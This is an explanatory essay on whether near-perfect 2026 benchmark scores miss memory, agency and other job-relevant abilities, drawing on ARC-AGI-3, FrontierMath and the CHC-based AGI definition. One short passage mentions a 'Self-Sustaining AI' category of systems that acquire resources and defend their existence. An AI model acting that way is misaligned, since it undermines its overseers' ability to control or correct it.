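# Do Perfect AI Benchmark Scores Leave Out Memory, Agency and Other Abilities That Jobs Require?

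## What a perfect benchmark score means and what a job asks for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by people who build or buy AI models to compare them. Benchmark scores influence which models companies adopt, what researchers work on next and how the public judges progress. By 2026 the best models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on several benchmarks designed to be hard, but they still failed at much of the work that people are paid to do. One explanation is that the benchmarks leave out abilities that jobs require. The abilities most often suggested are professional reading and writing, long-term memory (keeping what one learned in earlier work and using it later without a reminder) and sustained agency (pursuing a goal over hours or weeks, choosing the next step, noticing errors and knowing when to ask).

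OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, and 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a collection of research-grade mathematics problems. It also reports a score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work.

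### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each environment as a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by trial what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The designers kept out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that knowledge from text would help little. Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and the later ones combine ideas from earlier levels. A person should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes.

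The score depends on how many actions the player needs, where an action is a turn that changes the game. Reasoning steps and tool calls are free. For comparison, the foundation recruited 458 members of the public and let each of them try a game once, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100 percent therefore means, roughly, that a model finished every level as efficiently as that median player. ("Roughly" because a very efficient level can count for up to 115 percent and so make up for a poor one.)

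This baseline is harder to match than it sounds. ARC Prize describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, participants completed 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 percent. Astra did much better than a typical member of the public would.

A benchmark score can also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and repeated turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which it calls "harnesses". In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7 percent. The second used OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 percent with this scaffold, at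 a lower cost. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", it reached 96.7 percent in OpenAI's version, well above its best result in the standard one.

The difference between a good score and a perfect one came from what the model could keep of its own earlier thinking, within a game that takes a person a few minutes. This supports the view that memory is the weak spot, but it also shows that software can repair the weakness, at least over a short stretch. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent.

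Either way, progress was fast, as the leading models all scored below 1 percent in March 2026. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what models can do, but it also writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize doesn't make that claim because the test's games are deterministic, have fixed goals and, in its view, do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

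### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI runs, has a more conventional form. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero, even if the reasoning was good.

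Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public, so a score of 97.6 percent is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. Earlier in 2026 the best result was 38 percent, on a version of the test that still contained many errors.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it, including 28 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but the evidence suggests that this access does not explain Astra's score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those that Epoch AI had held back, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. Astra missed one problem in 41, so it must have solved nearly all the held-back ones too. It can very probably do this kind of mathematics. What that implies for other kinds of work depends on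 how people make benchmarks.

### How people build a benchmark, and the classic recipe

A benchmark normally has a set of items, which are the individual questions or tasks, an answer key, and a scoring rule that turns a model's answers into a number, usually the percentage it got right. It often also has a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the pattern with GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark. Its makers chose school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a computer checks whether the model's final answer matches the key exactly.

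Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the recipe that most reasoning benchmarks followed for years. The tasks were text-only, easy to grade and short enough for an expert to finish within a few hours, and human experts still did better on them than AI. This recipe was practical because a computer can mark thousands of answers cheaply in minutes, and two laboratories that run the same test should get about the same result. Epoch AI now considers the recipe obsolete because models have caught up with the experts. Its standard example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

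The recipe also decides, before any model sits the test, that memory and agency will hardly count.

A computer can grade an answer only if someone has fixed the right answer in advance, which requires a complete and unambiguous question. If two experts read a question differently, the benchmark's makers rewrite it or throw it out. Because the makers have already done this work, a good question never requires the model to work out what the person asking really wants, notice that a document is missing, or decide that some other question matters more.

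The restriction to short, separate items has a similar effect on memory. A model normally starts each item with no memory of the one before. This is partly for statistical convenience, since a percentage is easiest to interpret when every item is an independent trial. But it means that a model cannot use what it learns on item 12 to answer item 13, so a model that is able to learn this way gets no credit for it. Mistakes do not carry over either, whereas a wrong figure in the first week of a project can spoil all the work that depends on it.

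Even critics of automatically graded, single-exchange benchmarks still use them because they take fewer resources. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 benchmarks and excluded any that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, the latter to save computing.

ARC-AGI-3 differs from the recipe in important ways. It uses almost no text, players aren't told the goal, and what they learn in a game's early levels helps them in later ones. So it tests a kind of agency and a kind of memory, but only over minutes, and in games where a computer can always check whether the player has won.

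### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. This differs from models reaching the human score, because a benchmark can still separate models long after all of them have passed the human baseline.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and ask whether the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty to be expected from a test with n items:

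R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is lost in the noise and close to 0 when the gap is clear. (They divide by √n where a textbook would divide by n, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.)

In OpenAI's launch table, the five best models score between 93.7 and 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions. That gives an index of about 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high. On the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, the five models in the table score between 73.2 and 97.6 percent, and the index is only about 0.18, which is low. OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, but the test was not saturated in the stricter sense, because it still separated the top model from the others. That model had solved nearly all the problems, though,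 so the test has almost no room left to measure improvement in the next one.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if a benchmark really measures an ability, saturation means that models have it.

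### The noise ceiling

A score can also stop measuring ability before it reaches 100 percent, because answer keys contain mistakes and some questions have more than one defensible answer. The score above which a benchmark measures only these faults is called the noise ceiling. A model that scores above it has matched the key on answers that are wrong.

Even when experts write the questions, errors in a benchmark can keep a perfect solver well below 100 percent. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In June 2026, after a fuller check, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the key had wrong answers for all 19, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the old version. The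 correction also makes Astra's score of 97.6 percent more credible, because a model without access to the key could hardly score that high if the key were still full of mistakes.

Questions about everyday language have a different problem. Suppose an item asks whether "the man is asleep" follows from "the man is lying on a bench with his eyes closed". Some people will answer yes, others no, and others that one cannot tell. The answer key records whichever answer most of them gave, so the human baseline on a set of such items might be 85 or 90 percent. A model can match that score by guessing a plausible answer on the doubtful items, which does not show that it is equivalent to a human. The people who disagreed had reasons for their readings, and most of them would have looked again or asked someone if something had depended on the answer, but the benchmark treats all of this as noise.

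ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because a player either wins a level or does not. The phrase "human parity" still calls for the same caution. Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels, but this compares only the number of actions in these games, and only with players who finished the level.

### Construct validity

Even if the answer key is perfect and the model gets everything right, the test may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model is a similar case.

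Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in the field. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key. Only about a third compared the models with a human baseline, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The review looked at how benchmarks are designed, whereas Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on their 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities and the benchmarks measure them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, even ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A benchmark's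 label is therefore poor evidence of what it measures, although a mislabeled benchmark can still predict something useful.

A score can also mislead when the model is already familiar with the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of its benchmark, which use static grid puzzles. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model correctly translated the numbers in the puzzles into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a sign that such puzzles were well represented in the training data. A company can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, which makes a high score partly a measure of practice.

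Construct validity matters especially when machines take tests in a format devised for people. An examiner who gives a law graduate a written paper does not check whether the candidate will remember it next week, can find the way to the office, or will ring a client who has gone quiet, because nearly everyone who can pass the paper can do those things. A language model may have the examined ability but lack one that no examiner thought to test. People disagree about how often this happens in practice and how much it matters.

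### What a job requires

Suppose the owner of a small building firm messages the bookkeeper: "Can you sort out the Henley invoice?" The owner doesn't say what is wrong with it. The bookkeeper remembers that Henley disputed the delivery charges in March, that the owner gave way on the phone but never put it in writing, and that Henley is about to sign a larger contract. The corrected figure has to go into the quarterly tax return. If it is wrong, the bookkeeper will have to explain it to the owner, and perhaps to the tax office.

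A benchmark item on the same subject would give the model the invoice, the contract and a note of the phone call, and require it to calculate the amount due. A model might well get every such item right. The job includes that calculation, but also unclear instructions, context built up over months, tasks that depend on one another, and responsibility for the result.

Jobs differ in how much of this they involve. A benchmark could imitate most of the work of someone who answers simple calls in a call centre, because the tasks are short and fairly separate, but very little of the work of someone who manages a building site.

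Jobs and benchmarks also differ in their standard of quality. A researcher at Epoch AI tried out AI on tasks from his own job, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. He counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough that he would want to use it, which can't be checked against an answer key. He added that his forecasts for when AI would manage these tasks did not mean he expected to lose his job by then.

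A model is employable at human level if it can hold a job with no more supervision than a competent human employee gets. It need not be brilliant, and it can make mistakes, as many competent employees do, but the time someone spends checking its work counts as supervision. If a model does nine tasks out of ten perfectly, it would score 90 percent on a benchmark. But if it gives no sign of which task it got wrong, someone has to check all ten, and much of the saving is lost.

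Some people who work with the newest models every day think the threshold is already within reach in some occupations. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as a fully capable AI engineer. In its tests, the model started and stopped training runs, read the logs, found and fixed faults, and directed dozens of other agents. Latent Space considers this roughly what a company pays a junior engineer to do. This is one team's account of its own projects, and OpenAI gave the team early access to the model. The team members, who are experts, chose the tasks and judged the results, and they did not record how much they steered the model. The account still provides evidence that a benchmark score cannot, because the tasks were long pieces of work that somebody wanted done.

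### The question in 2020

Lukas Finnveden's blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* is an early and clear discussion of the gap between benchmark scores and work. It appeared in 2020, the year OpenAI introduced GPT-3. OpenAI had published benchmark results for eight versions of the model, from small to large. Finnveden rescaled them so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best possible performance as 1, plotted them against how well each version predicted text, and extended the curves. Scores near the top seemed to require at least a thousand times more computing, and more probably a hundred thousand to a million times more if developers simply made the same kind of model larger.

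Finnveden then asked what such scores would imply if a model reached them, and gave reasons on both sides. People judge a benchmark's difficulty by the reasoning they would use themselves, but models often exploit statistical quirks in the questions instead. On the other hand, a single model that did well on almost all the benchmarks after seeing at most a hundred examples from each would have had little chance to learn those quirks. It could probably do many other tasks of similar difficulty, including some that people pay for.

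Finnveden was much more doubtful about longer work, and did not think any level of performance on these benchmarks would give much direct evidence that a model could form long-term plans, understand particular people deeply or produce new scientific ideas. Part of the reasoning rests on a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which tasks differ in their "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made a system better or worse at the task. The horizon is about a quarter of a second of human reading for predicting the next piece of a word, but might be several days, around 100,000 times as long, for learning how to learn a new skill. Every benchmark in the post had a horizon near the short end of this range.

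Finnveden doubted what the scores could prove, but left open that larger models might gain these abilities anyway. In one of the three cases, they have. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and OpenAI has lowered that figure to 186 with Astra's help, which is a new scientific result. Nobody could have predicted this from the reading-comprehension and trivia questions of 2020.

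Finnveden was more confident about particular tasks, arguing that a system with near-perfect scores could quite easily be adapted to much of customer service and telemarketing, to a personal assistant's scheduling and routine emails, and to a research assistant's work of finding citations, summarising papers and correcting code. Companies might take years to put such systems to use. But Finnveden thought near-perfect scores would probably not be enough to automate most of what people do for a living.

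## The view that a perfect score can leave out what a worker needs

Finnveden asked what near-perfect scores on the benchmarks of 2020 would imply. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead listed the mental abilities of a well-educated adult and checked which of them a model had. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. This is the best evidence for the view that a model can get perfect scores on hard tests and still lack something that almost every worker has.

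The paper has 33 authors, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory of intelligence behind it. They wanted to define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a way that people can test. They define an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities, and they measure progress toward that standard with a score from 0 to 100 percent.

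### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory grew out of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many short tests and look for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually good at repeating lists of words, but no better than others at picturing a rotated shape, then the two list tests probably draw on a common ability.

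Carroll published a large survey of such studies in 1993, and McGrew later merged Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. The resulting theory has three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, short-term memory and visual processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 of these in McGrew's version. The top level is the general factor, or g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

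The theory is useful for testing AI because nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed it, openly or tacitly, since about 2000. These tests provide many tasks that each isolate one ability. A model might use its wide knowledge to make up for a poor memory in a long piece of work, but it can't do so when the whole task is to repeat an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day.

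Krakauer's own analysis shows why ordinary benchmarks can miss such a gap. On five well-known benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 language models, far more than g does among people. Although this looks like very general intelligence, the benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and none tests whether a model remembers anything from an earlier session. All five could rank the models in the same order even if no model had such memory.

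### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
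| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, understanding what others believe, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling what one knows, fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
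| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 also got zeros that the ten scores don't show. Its 4 points for retrieval were all for fluency, and it got none of the 4 available for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. This would matter to an employer because someone would have to check everything the model writes.

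The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the results by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test, since examiners can make up new questions. But two examiners may reasonably give different marks.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing for 10. Neither kind of long-term memory contributed any.

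These are 2025 figures, and newer models would probably score higher. As of August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on scores from the original table. The effect of the perfect scores of 2026 can still be estimated. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and lost only 3 points in reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 earned it full marks in both, that would add 3 points to GPT-5's 57. Any further gain would have to come from abilities that those two benchmarks hardly test.

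### The amnesiac with 90 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total score. They point out that a system could score 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

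An ability of this kind is a bottleneck, because a system that lacks it performs worse overall, however strong its other abilities are. Suppose the building firm from the earlier example employed this system as its bookkeeper. It would calculate every invoice correctly, but the owner would have to explain the dispute with Henley again every morning, and a mistake the owner corrected on Monday might recur on Tuesday. Although memory is only one of the ten abilities on the list, it affects far more than a tenth of the bookkeeper's work. The system would need so much supervision that it would not be employable at human level.

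The ordinary mean does not reflect this. With full marks counted as 1, nine full marks and a zero give (9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.90. A more flexible formula, the generalised mean, has an exponent p that determines how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones:

M(p) = [ (x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. For nine ones and a zero, the sum in the brackets is 9 for any positive p, so the result is 0.9^(1/p). That gives 0.81 at p = 0.5 and 0.35 at p = 0.1, and it approaches zero as p does. The system's marks stay the same, and the result falls only because a smaller p assumes that a gap matters more.

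Since no value of p is obviously right, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

Score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, with p running from −1 to 1

At p = 0, M is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which a single tiny score can bring close to zero. Negative powers of zero are undefined, so Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth.

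On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24 percent, GPT-4 gets 7 percent, and the amnesiac with nine perfect scores gets about 38 percent. Fourati's result for GPT-5 uses marks that average 58 percent. The published marks average 57 percent and give a result of about 23 percent.

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the formula is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 1 percent, a change nobody would notice at work, its overall score would jump from about 23 to about 36 percent. With memory storage at 30 percent, the overall score would reach about 54 percent, while the ordinary mean would rise only from 57 to 60. Much of the gain comes from this sensitivity, though Fourati, who ran a similar simulation, took the large gain as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability have disproportionate benefits.

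Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles. Those results are closer to GPT-5's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 does not test long-term memory, so a model could solve every puzzle in it and still lack long-term memory.

More fundamentally, the formula treats all ten abilities alike. A deaf accountant who got nothing for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would have the same score as the amnesiac, but only the accountant could do the job. In a real example from Fourati's appendix, applying the geometric mean within each ability cuts GPT-5's auditory score from 60 percent to nearly zero. The model had full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, judging music or telling similar speech sounds apart, gaps that few employers would mind.

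So the bottleneck argument is right about memory, but the reason is how jobs work, which no formula can show. For each ability, someone has to show that the job depends on it and that nothing else can replace it.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott argue that ordinary research and engineering can probably fix the weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed and accuracy. Hallucinations are one such weakness. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 percent of the questions in one test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models did so far less often. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the exception and needs a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

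Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A model with no memory storage cannot score more than 90 percent, so Khoja is assuming that developers will solve at least half of that problem. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he writes that newer models have made him more confident in the forecast, but he gives no new scores.

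### What full marks would cover, and what they would not

A perfect score on this battery would cover two of the three disputed abilities (long-term memory, and reading and writing), at least at the level of a well-educated adult. Long-term memory is worth 20 points. Reading and writing is worth 10, and GPT-5 earned all 10.

The memory tasks resemble things people do at work. The model has to recall the name of someone it met yesterday, summarise the end of a draft it read the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. In one type of task, it has to remember a person's preferences and corrections and apply them later without a reminder, much as the bookkeeper did with Henley. The delays in the examples are no longer than about a week, whereas the bookkeeper had to remember a phone call from months before. Still, a model with full marks would be able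 to retain new information from one day to the next.

The battery's closest test of sustained agency is planning, which is worth 1 point in 100. In the example, the model has to arrange a 14-day trip to three European cities so that the direct flights connect and the traveller can meet a friend in Bucharest on certain days. GPT-5 got the point, but the task ends with the plan, so the model never has to deal with a cancelled flight or a change in the friend's dates. Another point is for adaptation, which the battery tests with a card-sorting task in which the model has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on its choices. GPT-5 failed this, but passing would have shown only that a model can correct itself within a short exercise. An examiner sets every task, and none requires the model to pursue a goal for days, decide what to do next or ask someone when it should.

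Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, criticises the definition for leaving this exclusion unstated. A reader can infer it from the structure of the test, but the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Aguilera Briones compares the definition with Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades autonomy on a separate scale.

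Hendrycks and colleagues do have a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", for systems that can operate on their own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend their existence. This is far more than an employer would require, and it includes abilities no employer would want. The ordinary initiative of a competent employee falls between the two definitions. One reason may be that psychologists usually study persistence and initiative as part of personality and motivation, so a theory of intelligence has no obvious place for them.

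The battery also leaves out specialised know-how. McGrew's 16 broad abilities include domain-specific knowledge, but Hendrycks and colleagues test only what well-educated people commonly know. A model that scored 100 percent would be something like a bright graduate on the first day of a job. Many employers hire such people but expect to train them, which is another reason memory matters so much.

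Even a high score within a profession might not be enough. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes between a model's benchmark answers, the output of a product that contains the model, and the finished work after a person has reviewed it. Good evidence about one of these is not automatically good evidence about the next. For instance, sellers of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up their answers in real documents, but Magesh and colleagues tested them and found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

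The score also leaves out physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a robot's sensors and motors. The score also doesn't include what a model costs to run, so a model could match a bookkeeper in every respect and still be too expensive to replace one.

"A Definition of AGI" leaves out the specialised skills of particular trades, and it says its score should not be read as a direct forecast of how much work AI will automate or how fast it will spread through the economy. A narrow technology such as the iPhone, it notes, can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. It says that such types of AI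 can arrive before or after AGI.

If Replacement AI can arrive either before or after a model scores 100 percent, a perfect score is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing most people's jobs. The definition therefore shows less about job performance than its total score suggests, but it does identify particular gaps, such as memory, that are likely to cause trouble in many jobs.

### Are equal weights defensible?

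Hendrycks and colleagues weight every ability equally to emphasise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weighting is defensible as a way to summarise how many kinds of mental ability a model has, but it is much harder to defend as a way to measure how useful the model would be at work, since a translator and an air traffic controller need very different abilities.

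The weights also depend on how one draws up the list. McGrew's version has a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubled its share of the total. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five areas and scores a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. A model could therefore be close to perfect on one list and far from it on another.

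*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that weighting abilities equally is itself a strong claim. A slow system can still learn and reason, given time, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience, however fast it is. Reynolds therefore proposes weighting abilities by how central they are to intelligence, based mostly on how strongly each correlates with g in people and partly on which abilities the others depend on.

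Reynolds's illustrative weights slightly worsen the problem that inspired the proposal, because they cut memory storage from 10 percent of the score to 7. Reasoning gets 14 percent, knowledge and mathematics get 13 each, and speed gets 6. With these weights, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 percent to about 64, and the score of the amnesiac, which lacks only memory storage, would rise from 90 to 93.

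This happens because a correlation with g describes differences between people. It shows whether people with better memories also tend to reason better, but almost everyone in such studies can form new memories, so the studies reveal little about what happens when that ability is absent. For the same reason, Krakauer's observation that g strongly predicts job performance holds for people but may not for machines. Reynolds acknowledges that the weights rest on correlations and suggests improving them later with experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the rest. Another suggestion is to choose the weights that best predict how systems perform in actual use. This would be the right method for judging employability, but the weights would probably differ from job to job.

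Reynolds's second objection is more useful. The battery tests a model once, and a single test cannot distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. Reynolds proposes three measures of stability. The first is how much a model retains. Reynolds would teach it something, check that it has learned it, and test it again after one day, three days and a week, each time in a new session without notes or tools. The second is whether the model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when conditions change, and the third is whether it makes fewer mistakes after feedback. Reynolds combines the three with a geometric mean, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary mean. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.545 instead of 0.667.

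This leads to the prediction that if two systems have nearly the same total score but differ by at least 0.2 in stability, the more stable one should do clearly better in real use within six months, especially on long tasks. If it does not, Reynolds says, stability does not matter outside the laboratory. The paper's figures are illustrative, so the prediction has not yet been tested on real models.

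### Must a machine have human-shaped abilities to do human work?

The ten abilities come from studies of people, and a machine may do the same work in a different way. Aguilera Briones notes that psychologists have validated their tests on humans, which does not show that the tests measure the same thing in machines. One working-memory task is to put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person who does this from memory has to hold the words in mind while sorting them, but a language model can still consult the words in its input. GPT-4 had full marks for this kind of working memory in 2023, but that does not mean it could do everything that a person with the same marks can.

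Aguilera Briones also considers a more radical objection, that there is no reason to require an adult's memory in a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones grants that this objection has force, but treats it as an argument for a different definition of AGI, based on performance or economic effects. Chojecki (2025) chooses such a definition in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, arguing that people usually understand AGI in terms of results and that models of human cognition are a helpful guide but not sufficient.

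For jobs, the objection seems right in principle, because an employer pays for the work. If a system found the note of the March phone call whenever someone mentioned Henley, the owner would not care whether a psychologist would call that memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. They may be correct, but this prediction about performance does not follow from the fact that humans do the work differently.

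It may not make sense for a machine to have every human ability. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that different problems require different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly and flexibly but make them poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects similar trade-offs in machines. If so, the best system for a particular job could score badly on part of the battery of tests.

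The human model can also omit abilities that workers need. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it cannot detect one that everybody has to the same degree. The battery includes memory because people's memories vary in quality, so it happened to test for something the early language models lacked. The theory could be missing another ability that all workers share equally and models lack, and a model could then score 100 percent without it.

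Adding tests of what a system does when it works on its own could reduce this risk. Chojecki's scale has ten dimensions, including autonomy, planning, memory, tool use and economic output. It measures autonomy by how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a limit, and memory partly by how quickly performance declines over days. Chojecki would still use the human-based tests first, to check that a system had a minimum level of memory, accuracy and reasoning before anyone let it work unsupervised. The system would then earn more autonomy through its results. The paper illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it does not yet show whether systems that meet the minimum levels do better work.

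## The view that high scores carry over to paid work

Hendrycks and colleagues scored ten abilities separately because a model can be excellent at nine of them and hopeless at the tenth. Ordinary benchmark results look much more uniform. A model that beats another at graduate-level science questions will probably also beat it at programming, answering questions about long documents and preparing a quotation for a client. People who expect high scores to carry over to paid work think all these tasks draw largely on one ability. On this view, whatever makes a model better at academic tests also makes it better at work, so employability is not a separate quality that a model with perfect scores might lack.

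Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. A developer who raises that ability gets a model that is better at everything. Epoch AI presents the deep world as one of two possibilities and leans slightly toward the other.

The simplest evidence for this view is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical order). Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A programming test therefore predicts how models rank on a mathematics test almost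 as well as a second mathematics test does.

### How factor analysis works

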